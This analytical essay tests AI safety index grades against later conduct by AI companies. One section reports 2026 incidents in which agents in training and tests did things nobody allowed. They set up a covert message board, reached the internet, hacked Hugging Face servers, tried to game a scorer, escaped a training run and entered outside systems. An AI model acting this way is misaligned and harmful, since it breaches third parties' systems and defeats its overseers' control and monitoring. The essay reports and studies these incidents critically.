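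The forecast gives a base rate for how companies in general behave. A reader who started from it in December 2025 would have read Anthropic's C+ as praise for a framework likely to loosen as the stakes rose, and would have given less weight to the parts that only mattered if the company stopped.

Anthropic's later policy revisions are early evidence of what followed the July 2026 grades. Some of the spring changes strengthened the policy and others weakened it. In April the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review and approve the reviewers, and stated explicitly that it could still pause when the policy did not require it. On 8 July, five weeks after the Index's evidence cut-off, it published version 3.4. By then the policy's appendix included the statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which is an intention rather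 than a commitment.

Version 3.4 also reduced access to fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the material was too sensitive to share widely. It narrowed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as well. Anthropic will not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress stays steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The company reasons that a steady trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify a runaway acceleration. In version 3.0, this threshold determined when outside review became compulsory and when the remaining promises to delay applied, so narrowing it probably means that both will take effect later.

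## Unauthorized actions by AI agents in 2026

In the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, Anthropic ranked first, OpenAI second and Meta fourth. The largest safety failures after those grades came from AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision by running software and using online tools. Between July and September, all three companies disclosed that agents in their tests had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

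This edition offers a cleaner test of the grades than any earlier one. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and the grades came out on 7 July, so the reviewers knew almost nothing of the incidents described below. Some of these incidents had already happened by 3 June but weren't yet public. They can't show whether a grade predicted later conduct, but they do test whether it was accurate when the reviewers gave it.

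### The attack on Hugging Face

The most fully documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble started two months before the attack. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training environments, the agents were not supposed to use the internet or contact one another. On 12 May, an agent left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Agents went on to use the service as a message board, and on 26 May one of them used it to access the internet.

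An internal team noticed some of this in late May. OpenAI writes that the people who handled a security problem on the same service on 5 July did not recognize the significance of what the team had noticed. Their repairs happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

These tests measured how well a model could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public, to find out what the models could do. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They began looking for answers on other companies' systems, and within days they were running their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face said the only customer content the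 agents opened was five datasets that appeared related to hacking tests, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

OpenAI allowed an on-site investigation by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They spent the following days trying to make the automatic scorer accept the cheat, because they believed it checked how they had reached an answer. OpenAI's version of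 the scorer had no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

### The other cases

OpenAI had other incidents. In September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The Australian government opened a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent read non-public files and wrote to an internal government server (YAC News, *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents*, 2026). On 20 September, an agent escaped from a training run and contacted an outside chatbot.

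Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta's case became public in August. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) places the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta breaches in July and August, but those are probably the dates of disclosure, since Anthropic's breaches went back to April.

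The case involving Google's model is different because an outside research company, Trajectory Labs, was running the agents. In October it gave them an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. According to a Russian-language account, AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), about 40 agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for confidential material. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

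| Developer | Incident | Before or after 3 June | Became public | Known to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | An agent acted without permission | Before | Before 3 June | Yes |
| Anthropic | Models breached three organisations during tests | Began before, in April | 30 July | No |
| OpenAI | Agents in training shared a message board and reached the internet | Began before, on 12 May | August | No |
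| OpenAI | Agents attacked Hugging Face | After, in July | 16 July | No |
| Meta | An agent reached an outside system during a test | Unclear | August | No |
| OpenAI | Agents posted on a German wiki | Unclear | September | No |
| Anthropic | Fourth incident | Unclear | September | No |
| OpenAI | An agent entered an Australian government server | Unclear | September | No |
| OpenAI | An agent escaped from a training run | After, on 20 September | September | No |
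| Google DeepMind | Agents run by another firm probed Epoch AI's website | After, in October | November | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | A model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test by Cohere | Unclear | October | No |

The forward test is therefore less clean than the Index's dates suggest. The attack on Hugging Face came after the cut-off, but the behaviour that led to it started three weeks before, and at least one team at OpenAI had seen part of it by then. Only the escape on 20 September and the Epoch AI case clearly took place entirely after 3 June, and the Epoch AI case is weak evidence of how carefully Google runs its own tests.

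### What the grades missed

OpenAI ranked first for Risk Assessment in July with a C+, largely because of the breadth of its testing. Within two weeks, the public learned that its agents had attacked another company during this kind of testing. The attack does not contradict the grade, because the domain covers how thoroughly a company tests its flagship models, not whether it can run the tests safely. The research model mainly responsible for the attack was also not a flagship, and OpenAI never intended to release it, so a review of the company's pre-release testing would have missed the model.

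The reviewers did identify a related risk. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the institute concluded that this period had gone largely unassessed. It advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before that use began. The advice was about employees using a finished model, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in training and tests. Still, someone who read the recommendation would have known that OpenAI's safety checks were weakest before release, which the C+ grade did not show.

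The Index's Existential Safety domain was more accurate. One of its indicators covers whether companies use technical controls to detect and prevent bad behaviour by models inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic got a D+ in the domain, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The institute was right that no developer had adequate controls, and events at OpenAI soon supported this. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. But the domain still ranked OpenAI and Anthropic highest, and if the reviewers weighted its four indicators equally, the one on internal controls contributed only 1/24 of the overall grade.

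Better questions might not have revealed the hidden incidents. The institute's survey included three questions on internal deployment, but OpenAI's account suggests that managers did not yet understand what the team had seen in late May, and so could not have reported it. Anthropic's position in early June is harder to judge, because its breaches went back to April but what it could have reported depends on when it discovered them.

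### Why the highest-graded companies had the incidents

If three of the nine companies in the Index had suffered such breaches at random, all three would have been among the top four only about one time in 21. The connection with the grades is therefore probably not a coincidence, but that doesn't mean good grades cause breaches. The top companies also have stronger models and more agents, and they publish more about what goes wrong. Some of them may also use the same testing contractors.

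Capability is the simplest explanation. An agent that can't find an unknown flaw in another company's software can't break in, even if its developer's safeguards are weak. OpenAI's account describes the model behind the attack as highly capable and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported in August that agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during security evaluations.

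But capability doesn't determine what an agent does with it. According to Cross, the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. So the company's training choices may have made the model more likely to misbehave, as well as more capable of it.

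Testing models from all nine companies on the same tasks in the same sealed simulation would help separate ability from a tendency to misbehave. If the strongest models misbehaved most often regardless of which company trained them, capability would be the better explanation. A rough test will also come with time, because OpenAI expects many other models, including openly released ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If capability is the main cause, similar incidents should then begin to appear at companies lower in the Index. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports what may be an early sign of this: Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test by the AI company Cohere. Cohere ran that test in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment.

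Exposure, meaning how many chances a company had to fail, is probably as important. A developer that runs thousands of agents on difficult hacking tasks has many more opportunities for an escape than one that runs few or none. Exposure may even raise a company's score on the Index, because testing for dangerous capabilities improves its Risk Assessment grade. Reviewers gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F in that domain because there was little testing to assess.

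Testing does not excuse the breaches, since a sealed test is meant to let a company study dangerous behaviour safely. California alleges in its complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's flawed testing environment (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Testing also does not explain every incident, because the message board first appeared during training and the September escape came from a training run. To measure exposure, outsiders would need to know how many agent runs each company conducts, how long they last and what share have internet access. No developer in the Index is obliged to give reviewers those figures.

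Differences in disclosure could distort the comparison further, because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. In the Index's Information Sharing domain, Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-, while the other six companies got a D+ or lower. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may be minor, but the published cases appear to be a small sample.

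OpenAI's greater openness can't explain why two of its most serious cases came to light, because outsiders discovered them without the company's help. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and independent researchers found the posts on the German wiki. Counting only incidents that victims or outside researchers found would remove much of the bias caused by differences in openness, although researchers may look harder at the best-known companies.

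A fairer count would require every developer to search its records using the same definition of an incident. California has come closest to getting such a count, but only for OpenAI. According to International Business Times UK, the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. If so, at most about a third were public. These cases were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was also examining Anthropic (TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*), but no comparable number exists for Anthropic.

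Finally, some of the breaches could share a cause outside the companies. Developers hire specialist firms to build and run hacking tests, and one of these firms, Irregular, has worked for more than one leading developer. If a contractor gave several clients the same faulty set-up, several incidents would stem from one mistake. This is at least possible for Anthropic's breaches, which happened during misconfigured tests. A shared fault would also fit the pattern in the grades, because companies earn credit in the Index for outside testing, and those that buy it tend to rank higher.

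A contractor can't be the cause of OpenAI's best-documented cases, though. The message board developed on the company's own infrastructure, the attack on Hugging Face started there, and the September escape happened in one of its training runs. For the other cases, incident reports would need to state who built the test environment, who ran it and which setting was wrong. Running the same models in another firm's environment would then show whether the test or the models were at fault.

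Of these explanations, capability and exposure seem to account for most of the pattern, because both help explain even the cases that outsiders discovered. Disclosure probably affects how many incidents each company appears to have had more than whether it had any. Whatever the cause, higher-graded companies did not have fewer serious incidents, so the overall grade did not predict them.

### How quickly the companies told the public

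The grades might still have predicted how companies responded after an incident. OpenAI's record is mixed. On 20 July it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and it said so publicly the next day. That announcement came five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in and about eight weeks after OpenAI's own team had noticed the first signs. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August.

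By contrast, OpenAI did not disclose the wiki episode, and it acknowledged this only after the outside researchers had published their findings, SiliconANGLE reports. It then promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. California also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation and, in the complaint quoted by Johnson, of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort since the attack, including notifying the organisations affected, according to The Vanguard USA.

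Both claims may be true. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that, by the state's account, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations, but the public had not previously heard about most of those cases. Warning victims privately lets them protect themselves and is arguably more urgent than telling the public, but it doesn't inform raters, who can only grade what they can find out.

Anthropic took at least three months to disclose its earliest breach, and did so nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests that OpenAI's admission may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records or to publish what it already knew. In either case, the admission probably explains the disclosure better than Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing does. To its credit, Anthropic reported breaches that apparently were not yet public.

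### Outside investigations and pauses

The METR and Redwood investigation gave outsiders an unusual look inside a developer, but under strict limits. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the company limited their review to the period from 7 to 13 July. That left out the first message board, in May and June, and the week after the attack, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

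A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* thought OpenAI was taking full credit for an independent investigation after imposing "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. The criticism is fair about the scope, but the investigation still produced facts that OpenAI's critics could use. In November OpenAI went further by starting a pilot programme that gives four outside groups access to its internal systems, though it can still withhold material.

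After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which reward a model for completing tasks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the escape on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked that pause to incidents earlier in the summer.

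These pauses complicate the reviewers' concern about weakened pause commitments, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both loosened their commitments by July and then paused some work anyway. However, the original commitments were meant to stop a company before a dangerous model caused harm, and these pauses came afterwards. Publicity and the threat of legal action also gave the companies an obvious motive to pause, which they would not have if they discovered a problem privately.

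The grades seem to have matched how companies responded to incidents slightly better than whether incidents occurred. The two highest-graded companies published accounts of their failures and paused work, and OpenAI gave outsiders access. But the Index gives credit for reporting incidents and responding to its survey, so a link between high grades and later disclosure partly reflects companies continuing to disclose. There is little evidence about low-graded companies. The one clear case known to the reviewers by June involved Alibaba Cloud, and they credited the company with having "properly addressed it", although its overall grade was a D-.

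OpenAI's response to unauthorized agent actions changed considerably while its grade stayed the same. Its security team took 68 days from the agents' first note in May to the alert that exposed the July attack. According to International Business Times UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

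## Meta: a failing grade followed by improvement

When the Future of Life Institute published its first grades in December 2024, Meta was the only one of the six companies to get an overall F. Tom's Guide ran the headline "Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard". By July 2026 Meta had doubled its score, from 0.65 to 1.32, and ranked fourth of nine companies with a D+. An improvement like this would normally suggest that the F was a poor forecast, unless the F helped to cause it.

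### How much of the rise came from Meta

Meta gained 0.41 of those 0.67 points between December 2024 and July 2025. The institute revised its indicators and its panel in between, and Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI all gained more than Meta despite starting with better grades, so this first gain gives no particular reason to think the F caused it. Chance may also have contributed. When a measurement is noisy, the lowest scorer has probably been unlucky as well as weak, and tends to score somewhat better next time.

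The later rise, from 1.10 in December 2025 to 1.32 in July 2026, is smaller but more convincing because those two editions are the easiest to compare. Of the eight companies in both, only Meta improved its score.

Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is weaker evidence, because xAI and Z.ai both fell. Z.ai finished fifth with 0.88, so Meta would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10.

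### What Meta improved

Meta published its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, in time for the summer 2025 review, where it scored 1.50 points for Safety Frameworks. Meta updated the framework on 14 July 2025 and published a second version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, on 7 April 2026. In the July 2026 edition, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with "strong threat modeling", which means working out how someone could cause a catastrophe with a model. Meta holds workshops with experts to identify possible catastrophes, traces the steps that would lead to each, and designs tests for those scenarios. If releasing a model could contribute substantially to one of these scenarios, Meta rates the model high risk.

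Meta's frameworks grade rose from a D+ to a C- between the summer 2025 and July 2026 editions. That accounts for only 0.03 to 0.08 of the 0.26-point rise in Meta's overall score.

Meta's testing of Muse Spark, which it released on 8 April 2026, according to Axios, was also part of the improvement. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would help someone make or release chemical or biological agents, so it rated that risk high. It concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Several outside firms helped test the model and, unlike OpenAI's outside testers, finished before Meta's staff began using it widely.

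Meta's choice of testers was less impressive. Meta financially backs Scale AI, which tested how well the model resisted harmful requests. According to the institute's evidence sheet, Meta did not specify whether its testers were financially independent.

The institute also lists as progress that Meta's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, cover catastrophic risks. According to its own evidence sheet, however, the programme pays between $500 and $30,000, covers only privacy and security problems such as extracting training data, and has not changed since Muse Spark came out. The sheet is probably more reliable because it is more specific, so this item should not count as an improvement without further evidence.

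Meta also answered the institute's survey in 2026, which it had not done in 2024. The institute had little other information for some questions, because Meta has not published its whistleblowing policy. Reviewers found the policy's quality reasonable. If the answers raised Meta's grades in Governance and Accountability and in Information Sharing by a third of a letter each, they added about 0.11 points to its overall score, or half its gain since December 2025.

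Another change became public after the July grades. In September 2026, ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had attributed the delay of a Muse model to safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so he had a motive to present the delay as proof that companies can restrain themselves. Still, a company gives up more by delaying a model than by publishing a document.

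### What did not improve

Meta weakened its pause commitment, as the three companies ranked above it did. Its new framework is also narrow, counting a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible to bring about today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreparable. These conditions may partly explain why reviewers complained about the framework's scope. Meta also did not disclose the test results that would make it rate a model dangerous in chemistry or biology. The framework improved Meta's analysis of threats but left the company more room to decide which threats mattered.

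Reviewers also wrote that Meta's record on whistleblowing was "brought down by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement", a contract not to criticise the company. They cited other cases of Meta suppressing dissent. This undercuts the credit Meta received for its whistleblowing policy, since employees are unlikely to trust a reporting channel if they have seen the company pursue its critics.

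The most serious allegations concern children. In lawsuit filings made public in January 2026, New Mexico's attorney general alleged that Zuckerberg had personally approved letting minors use AI companions for romantic and sexual purposes, despite repeated warnings from Meta's integrity staff. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the state's account inaccurate and accused the attorney general of "cherrypicking documents".

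The jury in that case ordered Meta to pay $375 million, at the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, and one of the institute's reviewers cited the verdict when grading the company. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, in violation of the state's consumer protection law. The verdict did not concern Meta's AI models, and before the trial Meta had asked the judge to bar any mention of AI chatbots. The verdict is relevant to how honest Meta is about safety, but it is weak evidence about how the company tests its models.

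Meta's D- for Current Harms was probably based largely on this record, because the institute had no results for Muse Spark on any of its four sets of safety benchmarks. The other eight companies all had benchmark scores, so their grades are hard to compare with Meta's.

The filings describe decisions that Meta had made by January 2026, possibly before it received the F. They may show that the F was accurate, but they can't show that it predicted Meta's later conduct. The weakened pause commitment is better evidence on that question, as is the incident, disclosed in August 2026, in which a Meta agent reached an outside system during a test.

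### Did the F cause the change?

Hardin (2024), in *AI Safety Index Released*, quotes Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist on the first review panel, as saying that such indexes can "encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches". A bad grade could do this by embarrassing a company's leaders or giving its safety staff an argument to use internally. But Meta was under other pressures at the same time, and the order of events helps to separate their effects from those of the grade.

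| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | The institute publishes Meta's F |
| February 2025 | Deadline for companies that signed the Seoul pledge to publish a framework |
| By 24 June 2025 | Meta has published its first framework |
| 14 July 2025 | Meta updates the framework, three days before the second edition of the Index |
| 2 December 2025 | The institute announces the third edition, in which Meta gets a D |
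| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta publishes the second version of its framework |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark |
| After 20 April 2026 | Meta answers the institute's survey |

The Seoul deadline could explain Meta's first framework even if the F had no effect. xAI had a better grade than Meta and published its draft in the month of the deadline. An F was not enough to make a company write a framework. Zhipu AI and DeepSeek got an F in July 2025, and neither had published a framework a year later, although Zhipu AI had signed the Seoul pledge.

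California's SB 53 seems to explain the 2026 changes better. The law requires a framework and model reports, and Meta's new framework and its testing of Muse Spark cover much the same ground. The model reports must describe the role of outside evaluators. In its key findings, the Future of Life Institute also links the fuller frameworks from Meta and four other companies to approaching US and EU deadlines.

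European rules seem to have had less influence on what Meta tested. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks that signatories must always consider: weapons such as biological agents, hacking, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Meta's framework covers the first three, and reviewers noted that its tests left out manipulation.

A change in how Meta releases its models probably contributed too. Meta used to release the weights of its Llama models, which let users remove the safeguards, but it kept the weights of Muse Spark private. This matters because Meta could call the remaining biological risk moderate only if its safeguards stayed in place. The Index also has an indicator for protecting safeguards from tampering, so a company that closes its models for commercial reasons can earn credit for safety. Reviewers also noticed a change in Meta's attitude to the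 risks of advanced AI after the company reshuffled its leadership.

The best test of the Index's influence is whether a developer makes a change that reviewers requested but no law yet required. One such request was the panel's call in December 2024 for outside checks on frameworks. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but only from January 2028. Meta had not acted by July 2026, when the institute was still advising it to set up a way of auditing its framework.

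A statement from Meta crediting the Index would add little evidence, because a company may prefer to describe legal compliance as a voluntary response to critics. Of Meta's changes, only answering the survey is hard to explain without the Index, since the survey has no other purpose. That change also reveals the least about how safely Meta builds its models. The F may have helped people inside Meta who wanted a better framework, but the deadlines and the new model explain most of what the company did.

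### Companies that did not answer

Other companies stopped taking part or never did. xAI answered the survey for every earlier edition, never receiving a grade above a D, but did not answer in 2026. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer either.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the news agency AFP that "we reached out many, many times" to Mistral, according to a report carried by NDTV. The French company, which came last, told AFP that the Index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, and the indicator on tampering does put companies that allow this at a disadvantage.

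But openness can't explain most of Mistral's grade. Z.ai also releases the weights of its leading model, and it scored 0.94 out of 1 on the benchmark based on regulations and company policies, the highest of the eight companies with results. Mistral scored 0.40, the lowest, and the next lowest score was 0.77. Mistral had also signed the Seoul pledge but hadn't published a framework, which it could have done while still releasing its models' weights.

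A company that gets a low grade may stop answering the institute's questions to avoid giving reviewers more to criticise, but its next grade will then probably fall, as xAI's did, even if its practices stay the same. Answering probably raised Meta's grade. Part of the gap that opened between the two companies in July 2026 therefore reflects how they dealt with the institute. This is a reason to test grades against conduct outside the Index instead of against the next edition's grades.

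### When a grade changes what it predicts

A grade's influence on companies can hide its accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rater gives ten companies an F and ten a C. Without any publicity, eight of the F companies and three of the C companies would release their next model without a safety document. The F embarrasses four of those eight into publishing one. An observer would then count four lapses among the F companies and three among the C companies, and wrongly conclude that the grades predicted almost nothing. The rater had judged the companies well, but the grades had prevented half of the lapses expected among the F companies.

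A rater could excuse every wrong forecast this way, by claiming to have reformed the company. The rater therefore needs separate evidence of influence, such as a change that followed its advice and had no other obvious cause, and there is little such evidence for Meta.

The effect would also vary by type of conduct. A company can respond to a bad grade quickly by publishing a framework or answering a survey, and Meta did both. It is harder to change how the company treats internal critics, or whether it will stop work on a dangerous model. The F looks like a failed forecast mainly for documents, which are the easiest to fix and an area where Meta also faced deadlines. It looks more accurate for the pause commitment and the agent incident, although companies with much better grades had the same problems.

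Meta's response to its D+ of July 2026 may show more clearly whether the Index influences the company. If Meta appoints an outside auditor well before Illinois requires one, that would be better evidence of influence than anything it did after the F.

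## Company ratings in other fields that have been tested against later conduct

One company's history can't show whether a grade predicted its conduct, changed it or did neither, but raters in other fields have covered far more companies. Since at least 1991, commercial firms have scored large corporations on pollution, treatment of workers and board quality. Researchers have compared those scores with the companies' later fines, spills, lawsuits and bad press.

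Much like the AI raters, these raters read mostly public material, weigh policies along with past conduct, and produce a score. The main difference is that investors pay for these ratings and act on them. In July 2006 KLD, a US rating firm, dropped Coca-Cola from one of its stock indices over its labour and environmental practices in the developing world. The largest US retirement fund then sold more than 50 million Coca-Cola shares.

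### KLD's environmental ratings and later pollution

KLD answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each company's environmental record. Seven covered "strengths", such as a strong pollution prevention programme or the use of clean energy, and seven covered "concerns", such as hazardous waste, heavy emissions or recent fines. Researchers often subtracted the number of concerns from the number of strengths to get a single score.

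Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, tested KLD's ratings on 588 large US companies between 1991 and 2003. They used environmental records that KLD had no part in making, which covered the toxic chemicals each company reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency, its penalties under nine federal laws, and its major oil and chemical spills. They also counted refused permits and forced shutdowns of offshore platforms, but KLD's overall scores did not predict those. Their models compared companies of similar size in the same industry and year.

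The study compared penalties and spills with ratings that KLD had issued two years earlier. It compared emissions with ratings from the same year, because the agency published emissions figures about two years late and KLD could not yet have seen them. The emissions test therefore shows whether KLD could detect emissions that were not yet public, which is slightly different from forecasting future emissions.

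A company whose net score was one point worse had about twice the expected emissions and 43 percent higher penalties. Chatterji and colleagues separated strengths from concerns and found that the concerns accounted for these differences. The table shows the difference in each outcome associated with one additional concern, before and after adjusting for the company's earlier record on that outcome.

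| Outcome | Sample average | One more concern | One more concern, given the company's past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | | Nearly triple | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties in a year | $2,040 | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Number of penalties in a year | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill | 14.0% | 16.6% | 16.1% |

The number of strengths had no clear relationship with any of these outcomes. Companies that KLD credited with strong pollution prevention had slightly lower emissions and penalties, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Companies credited with environmentally beneficial products went on to have higher emissions, more penalties and more spills than similar companies. However, companies credited with well-maintained plants and equipment went on to have fewer major spills, and those credited for their communications had lower penalties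 two years later.

Chatterji and colleagues warn against reading too much into single results, because they tested more than a hundred combinations of rating and outcome. They also measured only environmental harm, so a strength might still have predicted something good that their data did not include, such as a successful green product.

### Past records predicted better than the ratings

Even the concerns added little to a forecast that already included a company's past emissions. Chatterji and colleagues measured this with adjusted R-squared, roughly the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. A model of emissions that used industry, year, company size and all 14 KLD ratings had an adjusted R-squared of 0.745. Replacing the ratings with past emissions raised it to 0.831, and using both gave 0.832. Past records also improved the forecasts of the other four outcomes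 much more than the ratings did.

KLD could have used the same records, so its ratings should have predicted at least as well as those records did. It lost information partly because it reduced detailed figures to a yes or no. It had also flagged substantial emissions at only 53 percent of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to sales, compared with 81 percent of the 31 companies with the highest total emissions.

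Chatterji and colleagues also worked out mathematically how a rater should combine a company's history with a judgement of its current management. The judgement deserves less weight if it is unreliable, or if outcomes change little from year to year, because the history then already reflects how well the company is managed. They cite more than 100 earlier studies, in fields from college admissions to medical diagnosis, in which simple rules based on objective facts almost always beat forecasts that added human judgement.

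This supports the view that past violations predict later ones better than good policies do, at least for pollution by large US companies. It doesn't quite test stated policies, because a company was supposed to need a notably strong programme to earn a strength, not just a written promise. But if KLD's assessments of working programmes could not predict pollution, a rater who reads only policy documents would probably do no better.

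Being rated may also have changed the companies. Duurzaam Ondernemen, a Dutch site on sustainable business, summarised a study by Chatterji and Toffel of nearly 600 companies around the time KLD expanded its coverage. Companies that received poor ratings for the first time later improved their environmental performance more than the others. That may be partly because the worst performers had the most room to improve. But the study's design is better than anything available for Meta, because KLD did not expand in response to any one company's behaviour. If poor ratings prompted some companies to clean up, KLD's concerns were better warnings than those companies' later pollution suggests.

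### Scores that rose with disclosure

By the 2010s, investors were buying ESG ratings, which combine environmental, social and governance scores. *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) compared 147 US mutual funds that called themselves ESG funds with 2,428 others run by the same managers in the same years, from 2010 to 2018. The ESG funds held companies with higher ESG scores but worse records under labour and environmental law. The share of their money in companies with at least one labour violation was about 3.8 percentage points higher, though the share in companies with at least one consumer protection violation was 2.3 points lower.

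Raghunandan and Rajgopal examined what affected the scores, to explain how companies with poor records could score highly. They used KLD's ratings, by then owned by the financial data company MSCI, and Thomson Reuters' Asset4 ratings. Each set had about 9,000 yearly observations of companies. Federal penalties had no detectable effect on either score.

The amount a company disclosed did affect its ratings. Bloomberg separately scores how much ESG information a company releases, regardless of its content. A company that gained 10 points on Bloomberg's score gained about 3.5 points on Asset4. Disclosing direct carbon emissions was associated with another 3.9 points, but lower emissions relative to revenue did not raise the Asset4 score. The pattern for KLD was similar but statistically weaker.

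Critics also object that the AI indices reward disclosure more than safe conduct, and these results are the best evidence for that objection from another field. xAI's Risk Assessment score similarly rose in December 2025 after the company shared more about how it assessed risks.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared each company with itself over time. They found that a company's score did not fall when its penalties rose, but this does not show that high-scoring companies had as many penalties as low-scoring ones. They also tested whether scores reflected current violations, not whether they predicted later ones. A rating that ignores violations that have already happened is unlikely to predict later ones well, but this is an inference from their results.

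These findings are compatible with the earlier study, in which KLD's concerns did reflect past pollution, because the two studies used different parts of the ratings. Chatterji and colleagues looked at environmental concerns separately, while Raghunandan and Rajgopal used overall scores that mix concerns with strengths and cover many subjects besides pollution. A warning in one part of a rating can be hidden in the total score, as happened with xAI's low grade for Current Harms.

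The "low carbon" label, which the research firm Morningstar began giving to funds in 2018, did better. Morningstar based it partly on the emissions of the companies each fund held. Certified ESG funds held companies with slightly lower direct emissions relative to revenue than ordinary funds did, while uncertified ESG funds did not. Raghunandan and Rajgopal note that this is unsurprising, since Morningstar awarded the label for low emissions. Morningstar applied the label mostly after the years they studied, so the result is not evidence that the label predicts later emissions. It does show that a rater can avoid rewarding disclosure alone by measuring what it claims to rate.

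### Predicting the news

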